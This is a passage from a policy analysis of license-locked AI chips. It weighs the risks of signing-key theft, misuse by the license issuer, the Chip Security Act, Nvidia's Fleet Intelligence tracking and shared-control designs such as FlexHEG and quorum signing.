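Petrie's first defense is to keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files internally and never releases the key. This makes the key much harder to copy, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the system that sends requests to the device, because the device will sign whatever that system approves. Under the 2024 design, the intruder could stockpile licenses. The 2025 design limits the damage because each license works only with a nonce that a block has already produced.

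However, the 2024 design makes the device easier to protect. A million chips that each need a license every 6.6 days require fewer than two signatures a second, so the issuer could keep the device disconnected and have staff sign licenses in batches. In Petrie's example, the 2025 design requires about 23,000 signatures a second, which means running many signing machines all the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board acknowledges that traditional hardware security modules may not be practical at some scales. The 2025 design's key, which nobody can replace, would therefore also be more exposed to theft.

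Petrie's remedy for destruction is to keep several encrypted backups in different places. Suppose that each copy has a probability p of being stolen in a given year and a probability q of being destroyed, and that these events are independent. With n copies, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly np when p is small. The chance of losing them all is qⁿ. As an illustration, take p as 0.1 percent and q as 1 percent:

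| Copies of the key | Yearly chance that at least one is stolen | Yearly chance that all are destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1 in a million |
| 6 | 0.6% | 1 in a trillion |

After the third copy, each new backup mostly gives thieves another target. The last column is also too optimistic, because one dishonest administrator might be able to reach every copy, however far apart they are. Encryption helps if a thief takes only the backup, but the issuer must then store the decryption key somewhere, and losing it would make the backups useless. An issuer using the 2024 design could reasonably keep few copies, since the manufacturer can replace a destroyed key. An issuer using the 2025 design needs more copies because the loss would be permanent, but the effects of a theft would be permanent too.

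Using separate keys for different batches of chips limits how many chips an attacker can unlock with one stolen key. With ten keys for a million chips, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 of them. That is still ten times the threshold in Petrie's 2025 paper, which aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Keeping each batch below that size would take more than 100 keys. Because the 2025 design wires the public key into the circuit, the factory would probably have to alter part of the chip's printed pattern for every batch, which would be expensive. The keys would also have to be kept in separate places under separate staff, or one break-in could expose them all. Petrie also suggests quorum signing, which requires several independent parties to sign a license.

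Mixing different types of security block, another of Petrie's protections, would also make stolen keys harder to use but make it easier to disable chips. A thief would need the keys for most of the blocks to run a mixed chip properly, while an attacker who wanted to disable it would only have to destroy the keys for one type, because the chip's computations go wrong if any of its essential parts stop working. Some of the alternative blocks use a secret that the issuer shares with the chip, so the issuer would have to store a copy for every block. For a million chips with a thousand such blocks each, 256-bit secrets would take up 32 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. In 2011, thieves stole a similar collection, the secrets behind RSA's SecurID login tokens, which tens of millions of people used. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the industry links Storm-0558 to that theft.

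## How the license issuer could misuse its power over lawful users

Even if its signing key is well guarded, the license issuer itself could deny licenses to lawful chip owners. It could refuse a renewal by mistake, to make money, to put pressure on another country, or because the owner can't meet a condition it has added. Nobody has run such a scheme for AI chips, so the evidence comes from trains, farm machines, office software and export law. Companies have cut off paying customers, sometimes after a government imposed sanctions. Under current US export law, an owner who lost a license would have few ways to challenge the decision in court.

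### Refusals by mistake

Suppose that each chip needs a renewal every week and that the issuer wrongly refuses one renewal in a thousand. The chance that a chip gets through a year without a wrongful refusal is

0.999^52 ≈ 0.949,

so about 5 percent of chips would suffer at least one. With a million chips in use, the issuer would wrongly refuse about 1,000 every week.

The harm from mistaken refusals depends on how they are distributed. If they hit chips at random, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about ten each week and could keep a few spares. But an issuer would more likely judge owners rather than individual chips, since a company's chips often share a building and a purpose. The company would then have a 5 percent chance each year of losing all 10,000 chips at once. The average number of refusals is the same in both cases, but the second could put a small company out of business.

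In Petrie's 2025 design, the issuer would also have to keep deciding whether to grant licenses separate from signing them. A chip with 1,000 security blocks that each need two licenses a day would use 730,000 licenses a year. If software judged each license separately, it could make only about one mistake per 14 million licenses to keep the chip's yearly risk of a mistake at 5 percent.

An issuer that linked licenses to location reports would have to decide what a missing report means. A missing report is weak evidence of smuggling. CSIS points out that big cloud companies rarely run all the chips they have bought at once, and that many data centers have little or no connection to the internet.

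Judging what a chip is used for would be harder still. Ansari describes classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs by signals such as power use and network traffic. They have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of AI model, but only where cloud companies cooperated. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modeling, and no published study measures how often relying on it causes false alarms.

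Even a classifier with 95 percent accuracy would be a poor basis for refusing licenses. If ten of 1,000 owners were training a banned model, a classifier that correctly classified 95 percent of both guilty and innocent owners would flag nine or ten guilty owners and about 50 innocent ones. If the issuer refused everyone it flagged, more than four out of five refusals would be wrong. A careful issuer would use the result only to open an inquiry.

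The time needed to correct a wrongful refusal matters as much as the error rate. Spare licenses would cover a short delay. But if 10,000 chips, each costing $25,000 and lasting five years, stood idle, the owner would lose about $137,000 worth of computing a day. A 60-day stoppage would cost about $8 million, not counting lost customers. Officials might also prefer to refuse when in doubt, because licensing a smuggler would embarrass them more than turning away a startup.

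### A manufacturer with something to sell

Petrie worried that chipmakers would approve too many customers to avoid bad publicity, but a chipmaker also has reasons to approve too few. It sells new chips and support contracts, so it could profit by refusing to renew licenses for older chips or by causing license problems for customers who use independent repair shops. Letting a regulator decide who gets licenses removes the most direct way to do this. But in the 2024 design the chipmaker still writes the firmware and may run the delivery server, and a customer whose licenses arrive late can't easily tell whether the delay is deliberate.

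Petrie also suggests using commercial pressure if the government can't force owners of existing chips to install the locking firmware. Installing it could be a condition of favorable treatment when they apply to buy more chips, and perhaps of keeping their warranty. An owner who had already paid for an unlocked chip would have to accept the lock or lose those benefits.

In Poland, critics accuse a train manufacturer, Newag, of using hidden locks to win repair work. In 2022, several of its Impuls trains failed to start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them, and SPS couldn't find the fault. Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional operator that had hired SPS, charged the workshop penalties that eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). The operator sent the trains back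 to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found them working.

SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers, who examined the trains' software and reported deliberate locks. One lock stopped a train from restarting if it had stood still for ten days, apparently on the assumption that a rival was servicing it. This also disabled trains that were waiting in sheds. The hackers said that a later version took effect after 21 days, and that some software checked whether a train's GPS position matched a rival's workshop.

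Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes another train that locked itself every year from November 21 to December 1 and from December 21 to January 1. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* quotes a Dragon Sector member's claim that Newag charged around €25,000 to unlock a train. iFixit campaigns for the right to repair, so it isn't neutral.

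In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025), Newag denies that it ever built anything into its trains to cause breakdowns or stop competitors from servicing them. It says that maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and that breakdowns hurt its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without a license for the control software, and the hackers for interfering with that software.

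Newag had also suggested that competitors might have tampered with the trains. But as Woźniak points out, Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software, which makes it hard to blame the hackers for the locks. Poland's Computer Emergency Response Team considered the hackers' analysis trustworthy. The operator SKM Warszawa told Gizmodo that it had recorded one Newag train with a lock matching the hackers' account.

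Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts for a total of about 11.5 million zloty. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The evidence that some trains contained the locks is strong, but Newag's responsibility is still in dispute, and no court appears to have ruled on who wrote them.

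If the hackers are right, SPS paid penalties for a fault that its competitor had created, and its customer believed for months that SPS was incompetent. An operating license would at least be public, so a chip's owner would know to ask about it when the chip stopped. But Dragon Sector unlocked Polish trains by changing stored settings, and another operator disconnected the GPS receiver. A chip's owner wouldn't have these options, because Petrie's locks are supposed to prevent such repairs.

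### Governments and remote cut-offs

Aarne and Petrie accept that a government issuing operating licenses would gain substantial power over individual users and could abuse it. They contrast this with a region lock, which would stop a chip from working if it couldn't prove it was near an approved server. Whoever ran the servers could choose where chips worked but couldn't target one chip among those nearby. An operating license is specific to one chip, so a government could use it against a particular company, laboratory or ministry.

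Four recent cases are the closest precedents for a remote cut-off. They differ in what was technically possible, whether the company was willing, and whether any law required it to act.

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and shipped some of them to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't use the machines because someone had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* bases this account on one Ukrainian businessman. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealership with the shutdown, while Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credits Deere. The Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said that machines had been locked remotely, which gives the story some support (DW, *How farm vehicles stolen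 by Russia were remotely disabled*, 2022).

If the account is right, someone was able and willing to stop heavy equipment from hundreds of miles away. No report mentions a government order. The lock worked for the rightful owner against thieves, which counts in favor of such locks, but the same command would presumably work on a tractor a farmer had paid for.

The clearest example of legal pressure involves the International Criminal Court. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services, but said that it had discussed the matter with the court throughout and had never suspended service to the court itself. It is unclear from these accounts who made the final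 decision to end his access. US sanctions generally forbid American companies from providing services to a sanctioned person, so Microsoft had a legal reason to act, whatever it preferred.

Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licenses and that neither US nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the services about a week after stopping them. Microsoft also does business in the EU, so it may have worried about breaking European law, but it still applied EU sanctions to a customer in India, which hadn't adopted them.

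ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and its customer TSMC could remotely disable those machines if China invaded Taiwan. Nobody is known to have used this ability. If TSMC agreed to the arrangement, the case is more like that of the farm machines than one of a supplier acting against its customer.

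In the four cases, no government stopped a lawful owner's machines to win a concession. Microsoft's customers lost online services, and the machine that received Khan's email belonged to Microsoft. An operating license would extend that kind of control to hardware in the customer's own building.

A government could pressure data center owners without withholding any licenses, just by hinting that the next set might arrive late. A data center with 10,000 H100s gets about $900,000 worth of computing from each set of 6.6-day licenses, so its owner would take such a hint seriously. Chinese regulators voiced a similar fear about the H20. Frequent threats would drive customers away, but while they have few other suppliers, that would restrain the issuer only slowly.

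### Conditions that widen

An issuer could begin with a short application and automatic renewals, then add questions. For example, a regulator that began by asking whether a chip was still in Malaysia could later ask which models the chip trained and who used them, and deny licenses to owners whose answers it disliked. Petrie notes that another firmware update could add finer controls than on and off.

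With frequent renewals, any new rule would also apply to chips customers had already bought. In September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on the list. In November, after the United States and China reached a trade truce, it suspended the change for a year. A newly covered subsidiary faced restrictions on buying more chips but could keep using those it had. If operating licenses had followed the same list, the subsidiary's chips could have stopped within about a week and stayed off until the truce.

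It is uncertain whether an issuer would widen the conditions this way, and supporters have suggested limits. Aarne and Petrie would use the system only against genuine threats to international security and write protections into national laws or even constitutions. They also propose that chips always allow a baseline of computing, regardless of the current rules. Under this proposal, a small cluster with limited network connections could run anything, and authorities could permanently approve certain work, such as running a model they had found safe.

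That would protect a university with a few chips, or a hospital that runs an approved model. It would do less for a startup training new models on a large cluster. The chip would also have to measure the size of its cluster or recognize the approved work, which Petrie's simpler locks can't do. Aarne and Petrie would ideally have the chips permanently block certain abusive rules, but admit that this may not be technically feasible.

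### What a refused owner could do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main authority, exempts export-control decisions from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave it, but those cases are harder to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers. In 2022, a federal appeals court declined to block the listing while the case continued, because it thought the company was unlikely to win.

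Before denying an export license, BIS normally tells the applicant and allows 20 days for a response, but it can suspend or revoke an existing export license without notice. A company can appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, but the decision normally stays in force during the appeal. If BIS treated operating licenses the same way, a chip with one spare 6.6-day license could easily stop working before the appeal ended.

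Congress wrote those rules for exports, so it would probably have to pass a new law before anyone could require American companies to renew licenses for chips in the United States. That law could allow full court review. An American owner could also argue that stopping a chip deprives the owner of property without due process. Foreign companies with no property or presence in the country would be the most likely to be refused a license, and US courts have generally held that they can't make that constitutional claim.

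The proposals give lawful users little protection. Petrie's 2024 paper includes no notice, grace period or appeal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could accept a license from any one of several major states, so a user refused by one state could ask another. CSIS reads the draft Chip Security Act as forbidding features that disable a chip without due process.

An issuer could also avoid an appeal by never making a formal decision. If it delays licenses, as Petrie would allow in an emergency, an owner who is still waiting has no refusal to contest. Some permit systems deal with this by treating an application as approved once a deadline passes. That wouldn't work for a license-locked chip, because the chip needs a signed file. An owner who won in court would still depend on the issuer to sign it.

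As a partial remedy under the 2024 design, the issuer could sign several months of licenses in advance and leave them with a court or an independent trustee, who would release them during an appeal. This would weaken controls on smuggling only slightly, since 90 days' use of a $25,000 H100 is worth about $1,230. But it would also defeat an emergency halt, so a regulator would probably demand an exception for emergencies and might then interpret it broadly. Under the 2025 design, the trustee would need a signing key instead of a stock of licenses.

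### Whether owning the chip makes a difference

A license lock would give governments little additional power over a company that rents its computing, because they can already interrupt cloud services, and a provider can close an account without touching the customer's hardware. CSIS favors making cloud companies verify their customers and watch for high-risk AI work. A lock would add more power over a company that owns its chips. Governments can already restrict spare parts and ban new sales, but without a lock, the chips a company already owns keep running after a supplier or government turns against it.

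| Measure | Effect on chips the customer owns | How soon computing stops | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cut-off | None | At once, for rented chips | Rent elsewhere or use its own chips |
| Ban on new sales | They keep working | As old chips wear out | Buy from another supplier |
| No spare parts or support | They keep working until they fail | Over months or years | Use independent repairers or take parts from other machines |
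| No operating license | They stop | When stored licenses run out; at the next restart in the 2025 design | Appeal, or find another authorized issuer |

Withholding licenses would shut down an owner's chips much faster than cutting off its supply of replacements. If the issuer withheld 6.6-day licenses from an owner with no spare licenses, none of its chips would be running after a week of continuous use. If the owner instead couldn't replace failed chips, and 5 percent failed each year, 77 percent would still be running after five years. It would have years to find another supplier or negotiate.

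An operating license also gives a government more reach abroad, because it can stop chips in another country just by refusing to sign their licenses. If the chips were unlocked, it would have to find them and persuade the other government to seize them.

License checks differ in kind from sales bans and repair restrictions because the owner can no longer keep the machine running without permission. A company under a sales ban can still repair its chips, just as the Polish operators got their trains running. DW reports that some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around repair restrictions. Some of these workarounds may be illegal or unsafe, but they limit how much pressure a manufacturer can apply. A lock strong enough to stop smugglers would also take these workarounds away from lawful owners.

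A buyer who knows about the lock in advance has arguably bought something closer to a lease, and can demand a lower price or better terms. An owner whose chip receives the lock in a later update had no chance to negotiate. The objection is therefore strongest against Petrie's plan for chips already in use. It is weaker for new chips sold with published rules, provided the buyer had a real alternative.

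Aarne and Petrie reply that governments would adopt such a system only if they came to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some form of oversight anyway. Chip-based oversight might be more transparent and reveal less private information than the alternatives. This is a reasonable case for letting chips prove what they are doing. As they also note, an agreement based only on such proof wouldn't give governments a new way to stop individual users.

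## Whether chip tracking leads to chip disabling

Location tracking alone leaves a chip's owner in control of it. Critics expect governments to start by tracking chips and later decide whether they may run. In late 2026, a chip-tracking bill came close to becoming American law, and Nvidia said some foreign customers would have to use its own tracking software. Neither the bill nor the software provides a way to stop a chip. Turning tracking into licensing would take more engineering and another political decision, but the bill's latest public text leaves room for that decision.

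### What tracking and licensing share

Chip tracking and licensing both have to identify individual chips, and both depend on an outside server. Licensing also needs several parts that tracking doesn't.

| Part | Location tracking | Operating license |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the chip's identity | Needed | Needed |
| Contact with an outside server | Needed regularly | Needed for renewals, though people can carry the files |
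| Record of who should have each chip | Needed | Needed |
| Timing of signals to known servers | Needed | Needed only if the license depends on location |
| Protected count of remaining use | Not needed | Needed |
| A way to halt the chip | Not needed | Needed |
| Signing key and a rule for renewals | Not needed | Needed |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* points out that these extra parts make a lock harder to build than tracking. But Petrie estimates that a basic firmware version might take only months.

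Supporters of tracking stress that the software has no control over the chip's work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund explains in *The Chip Security Act* that it would run separately from AI jobs, much as temperature monitoring does. A chip moved to another country would keep computing as before. The group campaigns for the bill, but its technical description seems right.

Even so, tracking would make a later licensing system more useful, because an issuer has to know which renewals to refuse. A government that already had a list of chips, owners and locations would have much of that information before it built a way to disable the chips.

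### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is an optional monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in December 2025 and released generally in May 2026. A customer installs an agent, a small open-source program, on its servers. The agent reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds"). Fleet Intelligence works with the H100's generation of chips and the two after it, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It adds attestation only on the two newer generations, so reports from H100s are probably easier to fake.

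The system uses the servers' data and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. Light covers 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a brief network delay can add many miles to the estimate. With a 20-mile error, the system could still tell Malaysia from mainland China but could easily mistake one data center for another in the same city.

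On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that neoclouds would use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where, and that Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

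Nvidia hasn't given a start date or said what will happen to a customer whose chips stop reporting. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The chips should keep working, because the agent only reads data and Nvidia has said the software has no kill switch. Nvidia could still refuse to sell the customer more chips, withdraw support, or report the customer to the government.

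A failure in a chip tracking service is much less serious than a failure in an operating license system. If Nvidia's tracking service went down for 15 hours, customers might have to explain a gap in their reports, but they wouldn't lose any computing unless their chips also needed licenses that depended on recent location reports.

Customers can read the agent's code, so they might notice if Nvidia gave it new capabilities. That protection is limited because a license check would more likely go into the firmware, which Nvidia signs and customers can't rewrite.

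### What the Chip Security Act would require

House members introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described it as requiring chipmakers to build in location verification before export. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The latest full public text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered in June for the annual defense bill.

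Under this version, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Secretary names. The requirements could differ by region and company.

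Tracking software is only one way to comply. The listed options are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another organization the Secretary trusts, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks that time a chip's response to a trusted server
- other methods that the Secretary considers convincing

Operators of data centers with no internet connection could use audits. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips in the United States or to chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The Secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

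The bill is more specific than Nvidia about missing reports. The Secretary could require companies to notify BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, but would have to allow reasonable time for checks or repairs. The bill does not call for shutting the chip down.

Eastland reported on December 4, 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final defense package, with minimal changes. Congress hadn't yet released the package or voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act looked likely to pass, but its final wording could still differ from Huizenga's version.

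### The clause on kill switches

Supporters point to a clause in the bill that mentions kill switches and geofencing (making a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. FDD Action (2026), another group that backs the bill, says the clause ensures that required mechanisms don't affect how chips function.

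Both descriptions are stronger than Huizenga's text. His clause begins, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and lists mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". So the Act wouldn't order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the clause doesn't prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. A separate clause leaves the Secretary's other powers under export law intact. Huizenga's version also lacks the due-process protection that CSIS saw in an earlier draft.

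The distinction matters because the bill also provides for stronger mechanisms later. The Secretary would have to study possible improvements within two years of enactment, and then every year for three years. The studies must cover ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, a description that fits an operating license well.

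The Secretary would have to weigh each method's cost, its effect on performance and the risk of new security flaws. If an improved mechanism then seemed appropriate, the Secretary could require it for chips exported or transferred abroad, within two years of finishing the study. If the Act became law in December 2026, the schedule would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| First rule takes effect | December 2027 |
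| First study of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Last yearly study | December 2031 |
| Stronger requirement based on the last study | December 2033 |

That comes close to Aarne and colleagues' timetable for getting more secure mechanisms into enough chips.

A chipmaker would have good arguments that a Secretary could not use this power to require operating licenses. Every mechanism that the bill names checks on chips without stopping them, and Congress would be unlikely to grant a power to license every exported AI chip through a phrase as vague as "any other method". The Secretary could answer that the law uses the word "may" and that the kill-switch clause limits only what the Act directs. The chipmaker's reading seems better, but it might be hard to get a court to decide, because the bill carries over the limits on judicial review that apply to other export controls.

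### A bill that has narrowed

The Chip Security Act mostly became less aggressive as it moved through Congress, the opposite of what we'd expect if tracking bills naturally grew into disabling bills. The original Senate bill gave companies six months to comply and seemed to cover high-end gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech*. Huizenga's version allows a year and leaves out gaming cards. It also doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

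The Senate bill also ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that chipmakers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That overstated the provision, which required only a study. The group's point that RAND and CNAS had already proposed offline licensing was better supported, and it meant officials would already have had methods to study.

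Huizenga's version doesn't include the words about modifying functionality. The phrase about "unauthorized use" is less alarming but also broader, so the change is less reassuring to owners than it first seems.

### What the industry says

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Other trade groups argued that companies should test the technology at global scale first, that many data centers have no outside connection, and that tracking would make American chips less competitive.

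Nvidia's position on feasibility has been less clear. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could comply but had never put that in writing. Infobae, which relayed the interview, says Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

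Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that tracking is possible, but it doesn't prove that tracking works against people who cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a chip's operator can easily falsify some kinds of location report, and a smuggler has more reason to try than the customers who have installed the software so far. According to Infobae, CSET nevertheless concluded in September that timing a chip's signals was the cheapest of the bill's options.

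If tracking proves easy to fool, officials might abandon it or demand stronger controls. The industry's warnings about weak tracking could therefore help people who want a way to disable chips.

### Foster's next bill

Foster first planned a single bill covering both tracking and his boot lock, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act took up only the tracking.

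Foster now plans to introduce the other part in 2027. According to Infobae, his new bill would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it, and Foster's bill would add that ability.

No text of the new bill appears to be public, so it isn't clear who would issue the licenses, how long each would last, or whether a chip would stop working if it couldn't renew its license. A single check when a chip is first installed would pose much less risk to lawful owners than a weekly check. It also isn't clear whether the bill would apply to chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act doesn't cover.

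Foster will be in a stronger position next year because Democrats won the House in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majority at 259 to 173 or more. But even with support from both parties, tracking took about 19 months to get from introduction to the final defense package. Licensing would be harder to build and would give allied governments more reason to object, so Foster's plan alone is weak evidence of what Congress will pass.

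### Whether one step leads to the next

Critics can point to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which went from optional to required for some customers within a year, and to Foster's announcement that a licensing bill is coming. Supporters can answer that Nvidia changed who must use the software, but not what it does. More companies will have to report their chips' locations, but the chips will keep working if a company doesn't report. A wider tracking requirement is a burden, but it is weak evidence that Nvidia will add a lock. The company has publicly opposed kill switches and would risk foreign sales by building one.

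Foster's plan is better evidence for the critics, because it shows that one of the Act's main backers sees tracking and licensing as parts of the same project.

The critics' case gets more support from a draft Commerce Department rule that Reuters reported in March 2026. According to Gamereactor's summary of that report, *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, even buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed an export license unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and blocked buyers from linking them into clusters. RAND had proposed a similar limit in 2024, a "fixed set" mechanism that restricts which other chips a chip can communicate with. The draft rule combined monitoring with a limit on what a chip can do, though it wouldn't have made chips expire. The department wrote it without waiting for the Chip Security Act.

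The government could introduce a lock in the same way, as a condition for easier exports. Under Huizenga's version, the Secretary would recommend where the government might loosen export controls for chips with security mechanisms. A buyer in a country prone to smuggling might be offered tracked chips first, and later more chips if they also needed operating licenses. The kill-switch clause wouldn't prevent such an offer, because the buyer could refuse it, at least on paper.

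Congress could close much of this gap by replacing the clause with a ban on requiring any mechanism that stops or slows a chip, whether under the Act or other export law. The ban would also have to cover conditions on export licenses, or BIS could ask for such a mechanism in return for permission to ship. Foster's bill would then have to repeal the ban explicitly, and Congress would have to vote on licensing separately from tracking.

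## Whether sharing control removes the risks

Nvidia rejects any kill switch, while Petrie is willing to trust a regulator. A middle position is that a license-locked chip would be acceptable if no single company or government could decide whether it runs. Sharing control protects owners against one careless issuer or one thief. However, for a given number of signers, requiring more signatures makes licenses harder to forge but easier to block, so a change that helps the regulator can hurt a lawful owner.

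### The FlexHEG proposal

The fullest version of this position is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, which builds on an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should adopt such mechanisms only if they address concerns about privacy, security and regulatory overreach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) opened a three-part series developing the idea.

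A FlexHEG device would put an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could check what the chip was doing, sign statements about it, and block work that broke a rule. If sensors detected tampering with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

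Anyone could inspect the design and code, and owners could compile firmware updates from the published code themselves. The guarantee processor would check the rules locally and send nothing out without the owner's permission, so the device could work in a data center with no outside connection. Several governments would have to sign any change to the firmware. If the devices also used operating licenses, the designers could require signatures from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them.

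An open design is useful only if the finished devices match it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the series, suggests testing and physically examining about one in 1,000 devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one.

Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. One remedy is for two rival blocs to supply one processor each, with the device locking unless the outputs match. Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5 to 10 percent. With two processors, neither bloc could use a hidden back door to bypass the rules, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. The 2024 report raised the option of three processors that decide by a two-thirds vote, which would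 let the device ignore one faulty or sabotaged processor.

### How many signatures to require

Under quorum signing, a license is valid only if at least k of n independent parties sign it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for checking firmware updates this way, and the same steps would work for licenses:

1. The device calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file.
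2. It goes through the attached signatures, skipping any signer who isn't on its list or whom it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key.
4. It accepts the file once it has counted k valid signatures.

When a license needs signatures from k of n signers, an attacker needs k colluding signers or k stolen keys to forge one. If n − k + 1 signers refuse or fail, the license is blocked, because only k − 1 signers remain. These two thresholds add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of signers, making licenses harder to forge also makes them easier to block.

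Suppose that three signers are each available 99 percent of the time and fail independently. The chance that all three are available, as a 3-of-3 rule requires, is

0.99³ ≈ 97.0 percent.

A 2-of-3 rule also works when exactly one signer is down, which raises the figure to

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 99.97 percent.

The table adds the risk of theft, assuming that each key has a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year.

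| Rule | Signers needed to forge | Signers needed to block | Time without new licenses | Yearly chance that thieves can forge licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 1 | 1 | 88 hours a year | 0.1% |
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | About 30 seconds a year | 0.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 hours a year | 3 in a million |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 260 hours a year | 1 in a billion |

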